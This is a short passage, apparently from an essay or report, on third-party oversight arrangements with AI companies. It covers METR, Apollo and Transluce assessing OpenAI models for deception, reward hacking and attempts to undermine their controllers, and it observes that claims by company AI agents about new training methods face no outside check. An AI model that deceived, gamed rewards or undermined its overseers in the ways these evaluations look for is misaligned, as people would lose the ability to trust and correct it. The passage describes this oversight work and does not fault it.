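These arrangements assess models and companies more than individual research results. At OpenAI, METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest of these to a check on research, a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. If an OpenAI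 or Anthropic agent reports that a new training method makes models more honest, none of the published agreements requires anyone outside the company to check that result.
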